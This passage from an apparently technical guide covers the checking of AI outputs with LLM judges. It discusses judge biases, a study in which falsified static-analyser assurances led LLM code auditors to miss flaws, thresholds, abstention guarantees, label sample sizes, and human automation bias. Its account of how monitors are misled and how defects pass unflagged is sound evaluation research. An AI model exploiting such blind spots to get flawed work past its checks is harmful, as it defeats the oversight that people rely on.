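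Across the ten measures, the rank correlation between GPT-4.1's average scores and the human ones was 0.62 in retail but only 0.24 in telecoms. For GPT-5, the domain made little difference (0.54 and 0.50). Ten measures are too few for precise correlations, and the study compares only averages, which do not show how often a judge was right about a given conversation. The human scores are not always a reliable standard either. In one set of telecoms conversations, three annotators counted how many turns the agent needed to recover from an error, and their averages were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9.

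### Biases in the judge's scores

Some of a judge's mistakes come from features unrelated to quality. Position bias, for example, is a tendency to prefer whichever answer comes first, or second, in the prompt. The usual remedy is to run the comparison in both orders and average the results. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested this with four open-weight models on 2,000 human-labelled comparisons from each of three benchmarks. Accuracy rose in every case, by 0.1 to 5 percentage points, with the largest gain for the smallest model.

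Judges also tend to favour longer answers, and answers from their own model family or in a style like their own. Badshah and colleagues cite studies of both biases, but these date from 2023 and 2024. Length bias can be partly corrected. The AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark controls for length, which brings its results closer to human preferences, according to *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026). The simplest precaution against family preference is to use different models for writing and judging. The DIAL-SUMMER researchers kept the summarising model out of their panel of judges, but included an older model from the same family and warn that its results could be biased.

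Position bias matters mainly when a team compares two versions of its system, because a judge that grades one summary at a time has no second answer to compare it with. The other two biases can also affect single grades. A padded summary may score better than a short one with the same error, and a judge from the same model family as the summariser may score all its summaries too high.

### When one check relies on another

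Passing the results of one check to another can increase the number of errors that both miss. Developers often give a static analyser's findings to an LLM that audits the code, hoping the extra evidence will help.

Liu and Gao tested what happens when that evidence is wrong. They used eleven model configurations from four vendors and 916 pairs of functions, each made up of a version with a known security flaw and its repaired version. The models received the code and notes from the analyser, some of which the researchers had falsified. A false assurance was a note that the flawed version contained the safety check it lacked, and a false alarm was a note that the repaired version lacked a check it contained.

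DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of the flawed functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. In a replication with seven other models, four lost 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any configuration, and they sometimes increased it. The DeepSeek model correctly cleared 79% of the repaired functions with false alarms and 67% with true notes. The false alarm apparently led it to search for the supposedly missing check, which was present. After a false assurance, it more often repeated the claim and moved on.

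The DeepSeek model could spot the false assurances when asked to verify each note in a separate step. It refuted 76% of them, about the same share as for false alarms. Instructions to be sceptical were less reliable. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the original functions, but only from 38% to 45% on new ones, a gain that could be chance. Verifying the notes separately and then showing the auditor which ones the code contradicted raised detection from 54% to 66% on another new set. A second model gained about half as much, which could also be chance.

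Leaving out all assurances lowered the DeepSeek model's detection by 10 percentage points when the notes were true, so it is not a good solution. Liu and Gao recommend verifying a tool's guarantees before the model relies on them. Their experiment does not show how often real analysers give false assurances, since they wrote the false notes themselves. But a judge that receives "all tests passed" or "all claims supported" may well respond in the same way. If so, it will be weakest on the defects that the earlier check missed. People may also relax when they see no flag, as a later section discusses.

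### Where to set the threshold

A routing rule turns automatic scores into a decision about what a person reads. The simplest rule sends every output above some risk score to a reader. In the running example, only 27% of the 1,300 flagged summaries are defective. Moving the threshold changes both the readers' workload and the number of defects they never see. On the earlier assumption of two normal curves, the options are:

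| Defects caught by the judge | Sound summaries wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Defects passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5% | 590 | 43% | 250 |
| 70% | 10% | 1,300 | 27% | 150 |
| 80% | 17% | 1,990 | 20% | 100 |
| 90% | 30% | 3,300 | 14% | 50 |
| 95% | 44% | 4,620 | 10% | 25 |

Each additional defect takes more reading to find. Raising the share of defects caught from 70% to 90% gives readers 2,000 more summaries to check, of which one in 20 is defective. Raising it to 95% adds about 1,300 more, of which only about one in 50 is defective.

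Whether the extra reading is worth it depends on how much harm a missed defect does and what share of defects readers catch. Suppose readers spend three minutes on each flagged summary and catch 60% of the defects in it. Going from 70% to 90% then takes 100 more hours of reading a month and catches 60 more defects. If each defect would have wasted ten hours, the team saves 600 hours. If each would have wasted half an hour, the team saves only 30 hours, less than it spends reading, and should leave the threshold where it is.

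A weaker judge makes this choice much harder. The best judge in DIAL-SUMMER had a balanced accuracy of 68% for hallucinations in general. With that accuracy, a judge that caught 70% of defects would wrongly flag 34% of sound summaries. Readers would get about 3,600 flags for the same 350 defects, and nine flags in ten would be wrong.

Teams with limited reviewing time can instead set the threshold by capping the share of sound outputs that get flagged. Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY compared hallucination detectors at caps from 1% to 15%. Raising the cap from 5% to 15% substantially improved detection on three of their seven datasets. It made little difference on financial summaries full of similar names and figures, where the detectors' scores hardly separated correct answers from false ones. In such cases, a higher cap gives people more to read without catching many more errors.

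### Using disagreement as a warning

Another rule sends an output to a person when several judges' verdicts differ, or when the original model gives different answers to the same question asked several times. The BNY researchers studied the second method, which groups the answers by meaning and treats a spread of meanings as a sign of uncertainty.

Sending outputs to a person only when a model's sampled answers disagree fails when the model makes the same mistake each time. In one set of tests, the share of hallucinated cases in which all the sampled answers had the same meaning ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on financial summaries. On the summaries, a rule based on disagreement alone would have sent almost none of the errors to a person. Panels of LLM judges have a similar weakness because judges tend to make the same errors. Checking for disagreement is therefore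 a good way to find outputs that need review, but a poor way to decide which ones can skip it.

### Letting the judge abstain

A team can let the judge decide only the cases where it is confident and send the rest to people, instead of using it to flag likely defects. This requires a usable measure of confidence, and the judge's own stated confidence is not one. In the *SCOPE* experiments, a correct verdict had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one only 45% to 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. A measure based on the probabilities the judge assigns to each verdict, averaged over both orders of the two responses being compared, gave the correct verdict higher confidence 69% to 82% of the time.

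Several papers from 2026 add a statistical guarantee. *SCOPE* starts with cases that people have already labelled. Suppose the team wants at most 10% of accepted verdicts to be wrong. Each correct verdict that the judge would accept adds 0.1 to a score, and each wrong one subtracts 0.9. The method then chooses the loosest confidence threshold at which the score is at least 1. If the judge would accept 200 of the labelled cases, up to 19 may be wrong. The required score of 1 leaves a margin for the next, unlabelled case.

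With a target error rate of 10%, between 9.7% and 9.9% of the accepted verdicts were wrong in tests. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, the judges would have been wrong 22% to 27% of the time if they had never abstained. To meet the 10% target, they had to abstain on roughly half to three-quarters of the cases, depending on the model. With a 5% target, even the best judge decided only 7% of the cases.

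*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) adds a step before a person gets involved. If the LLM judge is not confident enough about whether an answer is correct, it receives web search results and tries again, with a separate confidence threshold for the second attempt. When the method allowed up to 20% of accepted verdicts to be wrong, this step raised the share of cases one judge could decide from 7% to 82% on a set of factual questions. But with a 5% limit, none of the four judges could decide more than 2% of cases on two of the four datasets, which would leave people to judge nearly all of those cases.

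### What the guarantees assume

Both methods assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones, as if the labelled cases had been picked at random from all of them. Statisticians call a slightly weaker form of this assumption exchangeability. The assumption fails if the team labels project meetings and then sells the product to hospitals, or if it changes the model that writes the summaries. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) recommends monitoring for such shifts and recalculating the thresholds when they occur, but it does not specify how people should review the cases on which the judges abstain.

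The proof in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the method tries many pairs and keeps the one that lets the judge decide the most cases, so the paper also reports a stricter version that corrects for this search. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) shows that some earlier guarantees depend on errors becoming rarer as confidence rises, which stops being true when a judge must choose among many answers. It restores the guarantee by splitting the decision into two stages.

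The guarantees also depend on the labels being correct. In the main experiments of *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the labels came from another language model that compared each answer with a reference. And the guarantees apply only on average across all cases, so the permitted errors could all involve one customer or one type of defect.

The guarantee limits wrong verdicts, not defective outputs, which is a bigger problem for a team that relies on the judge to find defects. In the running example, a judge that approved everything would meet a 5% target. The team should instead apply the method only to the summaries the judge passes and limit the share of those that are defective.

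With a limit of 1%, each sound summary adds 0.01 to the total and each defective one subtracts 0.99. The labelled set must then include at least 100 passed summaries if none is defective, or 200 if one is. The judge's current threshold would probably fail this test, since 1.7% of the summaries it passes are defective. Getting below 1% would require a threshold between those in the 80% and 90% rows of the table above, and people would have to read 2,000 to 3,300 flagged summaries each month.

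### Sampling what nobody flagged

Thresholds, disagreement and abstention all depend on an automatic sign of doubt, so none of them will flag a defective summary for human review if the judge passes it with confidence. To find such summaries, people have to read a random sample of the unflagged outputs. The sample can also help the team notice when its thresholds are out of date.

The retail system that Kumar M and colleagues describe evaluates about 50,000 chatbot records a day. Four annotators labelled 12,980 of more than two million records, about 0.6%, without knowing which model had evaluated each one. The system scored 0.93 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and detection for classifying what customers wanted, and the annotators found 89% of its translations acceptable. Neither figure measures how well the system detects false statements, and because only one annotator labelled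 each record, the sample can't show how often annotators would have disagreed.

In the running example, a random sample of 300 from the 8,700 passed summaries would contain about five defective ones. The team could then conclude with 95% confidence that between 0.5% and 3.8% of the passed summaries, or roughly 50 to 330, are defective. That range is too wide to settle whether the judge is good enough, although combining the human labels with the judge's scores can narrow it. But if next month's sample contained 15 defective summaries instead of five, the team would have good reason to label new cases and reset the threshold.

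## How many outputs people must check to correct a judge

Grading 300 of the summaries that the judge passed gives only a rough defect rate, and few teams can pay people to grade thousands more. But the team also has the judge's verdict on every summary, at almost no extra cost, and those verdicts can replace some human labels (each label is one grader's verdict on one output). How many they can replace depends on how closely they track the human labels, and they replace few when defects are rare.

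### Why high agreement is not enough

Many teams have people grade a sample once, compare those grades with the judge's, and let the judge take over if the two agree often enough. Kim objects that this discards the human labels after validation, and that a single agreement figure can hide large differences between tasks. In a study of empathic communication that Kim cites, agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of a conversation, where 1 is perfect agreement.

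High agreement also allows a large bias. The judge in the running example is right about 89% of summaries but overstates the defect rate by 8 percentage points. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge with 89% agreement can misstate a rate by as much as 11 points.

The bias can change when the system improves. Suppose a team scores models on yes-or-no questions by how often they agree with the judge, and every model is right wherever the judge is right. A better model then gives more correct answers only where the judge is wrong, and each of those is marked as an error, so the ranking is exactly reversed. When Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4's answers to score stronger models on a multiple-choice benchmark, the ranking was badly distorted even though GPT-4 was right 84% of the time.

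Collecting more verdicts from the same judge narrows the confidence interval around a wrong estimate without removing the bias. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge that accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of incorrect ones. They calculated 95% confidence intervals from its raw scores on 1,000 answers. At most levels of true accuracy, the intervals almost never contained the true value.

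### Combining the judge's scores with a human sample

Kim proposes a two-stage design instead. The judge scores every output, people label a random sample, and the team uses the sample to correct the judge's average:

estimate = judge's average over all outputs + average of (human label − judge's label) in the sample.

Suppose people label 500 of the 10,000 summaries and find 27 defective, or 5.4%, while the judge flagged 72 of the same 500, or 14.4%. The judge's rate is 9 points too high in this sample. It flagged 13% of all the summaries, so the corrected estimate is 13% − 9%, or 4%.

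This is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed for combining a few measurements with many machine predictions. It requires no assumptions about how the predictions were made. The judge may favour long summaries or miss omissions, but a random sample will still show, on average, how far its verdicts are from the human ones. Kim derives a similar estimator by treating uncollected labels as missing data. The team knows each output's chance of selection because it drew the sample itself, whereas statisticians usually have to guess why data are missing.

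The guarantee no longer holds if the team labels whichever outputs are convenient. If people grade only flagged summaries, or only those that users complained about, the gap between judge and human grades in that sample may be very different from the gap in the rest.

### Kim's sample-size formula

Kim starts from n*, the number of human labels a team would need without a judge. For a share near one half, 200 labels give a margin of about ±7 percentage points. The judge's usefulness depends on R², the share of the variation in human labels that its scores explain. If the judge scores N outputs, the number of human labels needed for the same precision is

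n = N × (1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²).

With n* = 200, R² = 0.70 and N = 2,000, the number of human labels needed is 600 / 9.3, or the 65 mentioned earlier. Having the judge score more outputs would save at most about five more labels, since n can never fall below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here. Extra scores from a weak judge barely help. For a target of 100 labels and an R² of 0.1, doubling the judge's scores from 200 to 400 reduces the human labels needed from 95 to 92. With an R² of 0.8, the same doubling reduces them from 33 to 25.

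The team has to estimate R² from a pilot study, and if the pilot overestimates it, the team will collect too few labels. If the team collects 65 labels but R² is really 0.5, the result is as precise as about 126 human labels instead of 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value of R².

If the judge is more reliable on some kinds of output than on others, people can check more of the kinds it handles badly. Kim considers 1,000 outputs in two equal groups, with an R² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. Matching the precision of 200 human labels takes at least 94 labels, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101, so the gain is modest. A badly chosen split of 150 labels from the first group and 45 from the second gives the same precision but takes 195 labels, almost as many as the 200 needed without a judge.

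### The most a judge can save

Many judges will not reach an R² of 0.70. Dorner and colleagues show that, with a random sample and pass-or-fail scores, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than a factor of 1/(1 − R²). They also show that R² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the true verdicts no more often than the evaluated system succeeds at its task, so such a judge can at best halve the number of labels. Kim's example cuts the number by more than two-thirds, so for pass-or-fail scores it requires a judge that is right more often than the system it grades.

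In experiments on a multiple-choice benchmark and a chatbot benchmark, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. The experiments used models from 2024, but the limit also applies to newer models because it depends on how the judge compares with the system it evaluates. The main exception in practice is a task that is much easier to check than to do. For example, a judge that can run code against thorough tests may assess the code correctly far more often than the model writes it correctly.

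The limit applies to the running example because 95% of the summaries are sound, while the judge assesses 89% of all summaries correctly. A judge would have to be right more than 95% of the time to escape the limit here, and the required accuracy is similarly high for any system with few defects.

### Why rare defects need so many labels

In practice, this judge does much worse than the limit allows. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, confirm the rule that a judge reduces the labels needed by roughly R², and show how to work out R² from a judge's error rates. For a draft error rate p, detection rate d, false-alarm rate f and flagged share q, their expressions simplify to

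R² = p × (1 − p) × (d − f)² / [q × (1 − q)].

For the running example, this is 0.0475 × 0.36 / 0.1131, or about 0.15. Using the judge can therefore reduce the number of human labels needed by at most about 15%, compared with a simple random sample. To estimate the defect rate to within one percentage point, people would have to label about 1,825 summaries without the judge and about 1,590 with it.

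The same judge would have an R² of 0.375 if half the summaries were defective. When defects are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct detections, so reducing them raises R² more than catching more defects does. Raising the detection rate from 70% to 95% would increase R² only to 0.28, while lowering the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would increase it to 0.53. The best judge for measuring quality may therefore differ from the best judge for catching defects.

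With a judge this weak, the simple correction above is worse than ignoring the judge. The judge is wrong on 11% of summaries, while only 5% are defective, so the correction adds more noise than the judge's scores remove. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by weighting the judge's scores according to how informative they are. The best weight here is about 0.25. The judge flagged 14.4% of summaries in the sample of 500 but 13% overall, which suggests that the sample contains slightly too many defects. The weighted estimate subtracts a quarter of that 1.4-point difference from the human figure of 5.4%, giving 5.05%.

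The team can do better by using the judge's flags to choose which summaries people label. Flagged summaries make up only 13% of the total, but it is much less certain whether a flagged summary is defective than whether a passed one is. So the most efficient split of 500 labels is about 170 flagged summaries and 330 passed ones. The team then multiplies the defect rate in each group by that group's share of all summaries and adds the results. This is ordinary stratified sampling, and it avoids the 15% limit because the sample is no longer uniform.

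| How the team uses 500 human labels | 95% margin on a 5% defect rate |
|---|---|
| Random sample, without the judge | ±1.9 points |
| Random sample, simple correction | ±2.8 points |
| Random sample, weighted correction | ±1.8 points |
| More labels for flagged summaries | ±1.5 points |

For a margin of one point, the stratified design needs about 1,150 labels. If people already read all 1,300 flagged summaries and carefully record their verdicts, only the passed summaries remain uncertain, and about 500 labels on those would be enough. The judge's verdict does not help within that group because it is the same for every summary, but a graded risk score might.

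These margins are less reliable when a sample contains very few defects. People can expect to find about six defective summaries among 330 that passed. Each represents about 26 in the full set, so finding one more or one fewer changes the estimate by a quarter of a percentage point. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses predictions to decide which items people should label, reports that on one dataset of rare events, its confidence intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have. The problem is worse when auditing outputs that people have already reviewed and corrected, because even fewer defects remain.

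### Correcting for known error rates

A team that already knows its judge's error rates can use them to correct the flagged share without new labels:

defect rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

For the running example, this gives (13% − 10%) / (70% − 10%), or 5%. Epidemiologists have used the formula since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges because it still works when the defect rate changes. If the rate doubles to 10%, the judge flags 16% of summaries and the formula gives 10%. A team that subtracted last month's 8-point overstatement would get 8%.

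But the formula fails if the judge's error rates change. Suppose a new version of the summariser writes in a style that raises the judge's false-alarm rate from 10% to 12%, while 5% of summaries are still defective. The judge now flags 14.9%, and a team that uses the old rates calculates a defect rate of (14.9% − 10%) / 60%, or about 8%. It would conclude that the new version is much worse, when only the false-alarm rate has changed. A monthly sample of 500 might not reveal the change, because it measures the false-alarm rate only to within about 2.7 points.

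Such drift matters more when the denominator, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, is small. Here it is 60 points. If it were 20, the same drift would shift the estimate by 9.5 points instead of about 3. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that when a judge graded two models' answers to biology questions, this gap was 38 points for one model and 9 for the other. In one comparison on those questions, a correction that assumed the same error rates for both models gave high confidence that the less accurate one was better. Fiedler advises measuring the gap separately for each model and reporting it with its uncertainty. If the gaps clearly differ, the same error rates shouldn't be used for both models, though similar gaps don't prove that doing so is safe.

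The correction is also imprecise when the error rates come from a small sample. With 500 random labels in the running example, the margin would be about ±4.5 points, more than twice as wide as the margin from the human labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates than this correction in large samples. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two chatbot answers, and none would have beaten human labels alone, though one did on an easier benchmark. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines human labels, judge labels and information about the judge's error rates to estimate the failure rate.

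No formula can correct a judge that never flags a failure, because there are no flags to adjust. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. In 100 test conversations, its automatic quality gate reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

The cause was partly how the judge's findings were recorded and used. The LLM judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Most of these notes described problems with the shopping cart or with confirming an order, but the scoring rubric had no category for these, so the judge nearly always filed them under "brand voice". The gate did not use those scores anyway. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A person reading a few dozen conversations would probably have found the problem.

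### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods treat human labels as correct, so their corrected estimates include the labellers' mistakes. Suppose the people grading the sample catch 90% of defective summaries but wrongly mark 5% of sound ones as defective. They will report a defect rate of 9.25% when the true rate is 5%. Adding labels or judge scores makes the estimate more precise, but it converges on 9.25%.

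About half of these labellers' marks would be wrong, close to the result in a study of short hotel descriptions. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) paid 124 crowdworkers to mark errors in 496 AI-written highlights, such as a claim that a hotel has a view of the Hudson River. The researchers ran three pilots, recruited native English speakers with good approval ratings, and offered a bonus for careful work. The labelling cost almost £800.

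Only 24% of the workers passed both attention checks, which contained obvious errors. Experts from the travel company trivago then examined 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32. Only two of the 60 contained errors serious enough that a customer would probably ask for compensation. False marks were more common with longer source texts, and Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked a fact as an error when they could not quickly find it in the source. A meeting transcript is usually far longer than a hotel description, so hurried labellers may do even worse with meeting summaries.

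The remedy is to check the labellers as well as the judge. Two people can label some of the same outputs independently, and an expert can settle their disagreements. But two hurried people may both miss the same omission, so the expert should also check some of the cases where they agree. Kim's method does not solve this problem because it assumes the human ratings are a sound standard. If experienced people still disagree after discussion, the instructions may not define a defect clearly enough to estimate how common it is.

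### Choosing the items and the experts

Expert labels can be very expensive. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. Its method tries to make each label more useful for estimating how closely a judge's scores follow human ones. It draws 20 random sets of outputs and compares the judge's scores with those of other language models. People then label the set on which the judge agrees with the other models about as much as it does over the whole collection.

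Compared with random selection, this method reduced the average error by 18.7% and the number of labels needed by 32.5%, but its estimate may be biased. It works only if the judge's agreement with other models predicts its agreement with people well, and models that miss the same errors could make an unusually easy set look typical. The method seems suitable for choosing between judges during development. A random or stratified sample is safer for estimating a defect rate that will be used to decide whether to deploy.

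Experts are also limited in what they are willing and able to do. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. The teaching experts grew tired of repetitive tasks, and their limited knowledge of AI made it hard for them to write evaluation criteria. Some worried about having their expertise built into the training data. The team developed the criteria with the experts and combined the experts' reviews with developers' judgements and an LLM judge's scores.

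Dividing the work this way makes sense, but developers may miss a subtle mistake in an explanation that an experienced teacher would notice. The two-stage design can handle this too, because it works with any labels that are easier to get than expert ones. Developers could label 500 explanations, experts could relabel a random 100 of those without seeing the developers' verdicts, and the team could use the differences to correct the developers' average. The limit that Dorner and colleagues proved still applies: if developers judge the explanations correctly less often than the explanations get the mathematics right, their labels can at best halve the number of expert labels needed.

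## Reviewers who trust the AI too much

People who grade a sample can work from the source material without seeing the judge's verdict. But a manager who reviews a meeting summary before sending it round starts from the AI's version of the meeting, and this affects which errors the manager notices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes automation bias as acting on wrong advice from an automated system and overlooking problems that the system fails to flag. A manager acts on wrong advice by sending out a summary that reports a tentative idea as a decision. A reader overlooks unflagged problems by skimming a defective summary because the LLM judge passed it.

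### Wrong suggestions and missing flags

Researchers have measured both errors in mammography, before and apart from language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong rather than correct, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

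Sánchez warns against applying these figures to real screening, where AI errors are much rarer and a patient's health is at stake. Still, the experiment shows that expertise reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

In a smaller study, ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The researchers had chosen the cases to include many AI errors.

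If flags had the same effect on people who read meeting summaries, many more defects would get through in the running example. Of the 150 defective summaries that the judge passes, readers who catch 71% would miss 44, while readers who catch 39% would miss 92. These numbers are only an illustration, because reading summaries differs from reading mammograms. But a team that tests its readers without showing them the judge's flags may greatly overestimate their detection rate.

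### How over-trust develops

People have limited attention and tend to give less of it to things they expect to be right. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 analysis by Parasuraman and Manzey that explains automation bias this way, and reports that people skip independent checks most often when they have a lot on their minds. A good track record gives people a reason to skip these checks, and *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of medical advice from language models, notes that high accuracy can therefore raise the risk that someone accepts an error.

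A language model's fluent writing makes its answers seem more credible, but a wrong summary is usually as well written as a correct one. Checking also takes effort. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, people defer to an AI system more often when its output is harder to verify.

The draft can anchor the reviewer's judgement. Someone who reads "the team approved the budget" will probably look for evidence that it did, and may not try to recall the discussion independently. Human advice can have the same effect. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy suffered about equally in both cases.

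Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effects of effort and the AI's early track record in a randomised experiment with 2,784 crowdworkers. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had planted the errors. Some participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one, while others only had to reject it. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, and half of the participants could win a small bonus for accuracy.

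Participants who had to type in corrections rejected fewer wrong figures, which Bengio and colleagues cite as evidence that people take mental shortcuts. But these participants also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% versus 66%). Requiring corrections still makes review a worse safeguard if a missed error wastes hours and a false alarm wastes a minute.

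Neither the first three figures nor the bonus made a meaningful difference. Three examples may be too few to establish a reputation, and the bonus was only 75 pence for the top tenth of participants. At least for short tasks, this experiment does not support the claim by Bengio and colleagues that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour.

The kind of error mattered much more. Participants correctly judged 82% of figures with mistakes such as confused digits and 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% when they had to apply the definitions of the different emission types to see the error. Checking a summary against a transcript is a similar task, so readers may catch a wrong date fairly often but rarely notice a distorted meaning. The tests by Ramnath and colleagues showed that LLM judges have the same weakness, so human reviewers and LLM judges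 are likely to both miss distorted meaning. Beck and colleagues did not include a group that worked without AI suggestions, so their experiment cannot show how many errors the suggestions caused.

### Trials with language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

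Doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Because only three of the cases contained errors, the drop in scores on those cases was probably larger. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, though this was optional. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but the errors still lowered the doctors' scores.

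Evidence from actual practice is more reassuring but narrower. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their clinical notes. A classifier could hardly tell whether a note came from a consultation that used the chatbot. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but a doctor could still accept an occasional wrong detail without making the notes look different overall.

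Experiments may exaggerate automation bias among people who know their work and care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that suited their expertise, while many of the nine used crowdworkers with no stake in the outcome. A developer who must maintain the code, or a manager who attended the meeting, is more like the experts than a student is, since the student, like the crowdworkers, at least has little knowledge to check the answer against.

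But experiments can also understate the problem, because the AI in them is wrong so often. Three in ten suggestions were wrong in the main part of the mammography experiment, as were half of those shown to one group of doctors in Pakistan. When only 5% of summaries are defective, readers get fewer reminders that the tool can fail. None of these experiments involved code, which a reviewer can test as well as read.

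### Whether adding a person improves on the AI

Reviewers can also reject correct output. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found a larger benefit. They asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer questions alone, then again after seeing an answer and its sources from an AI system called CORA. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The paper's counts imply that CORA was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, so the doctors were still less accurate with its help than CORA was alone.

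This is the usual pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. Both express differences in standard deviations:

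| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The first row is a reason to give people AI tools, but it doesn't show whether a person makes a good safeguard. A safeguard has to make the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks down the 2024 analysis by whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. A reviewer may therefore add less, or even do harm, as the system improves.

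The results behind these averages vary a lot. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the 2024 analysis found losses in decision tasks but gains in creating content, and no overall effect among its studies from 2022 and 2023. Only 171 of the results in the 2026 analysis include a test of the AI alone, and its authors checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. Many of the experiments also measured how well people work with AI, which differs somewhat from searching a finished text for defects. These findings show that a team cannot assume its reviewers improve on the AI, though reviewers may do so in some cases.

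### When the evaluation score weakens the review

A team accepts a weak evaluation because people will review the AI's outputs. If the evaluation makes the AI look better than it is, the reviewers may be less careful, and the team then loses its reason for accepting the evaluation.

Suppose an evaluation misses most defects in a tool's 10,000 monthly summaries and puts the defect rate at 1%, when the true rate is 5%. The team knows the evaluation is rough, but its human readers caught 80% of defects in a trial. At that catch rate, even if 5% of summaries were defective, only 100 of the 500 defective ones would escape each month, which is within the team's 1% tolerance. The team then tells the readers that the tool is 99% accurate. They begin to skim and catch only 40% of defects, so 300 defective summaries escape each month.

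The escape rate is p × (1 − d(b)), where p is the AI's actual error rate, b is the error rate readers believe it has, and d(b) is their detection rate given that belief. The team is still relying on the detection rate it measured before it announced the score. The fall in corrections from 400 a month to 200 also tends to reinforce this mistake, because it looks like further proof that the summaries are good. If the team publishes that result, readers may relax even more.

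Some evidence supports this account. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters given a high-quality AI system assessed CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one. Lijo's AI reviewers also checked much less when their prompt understated the error rate.

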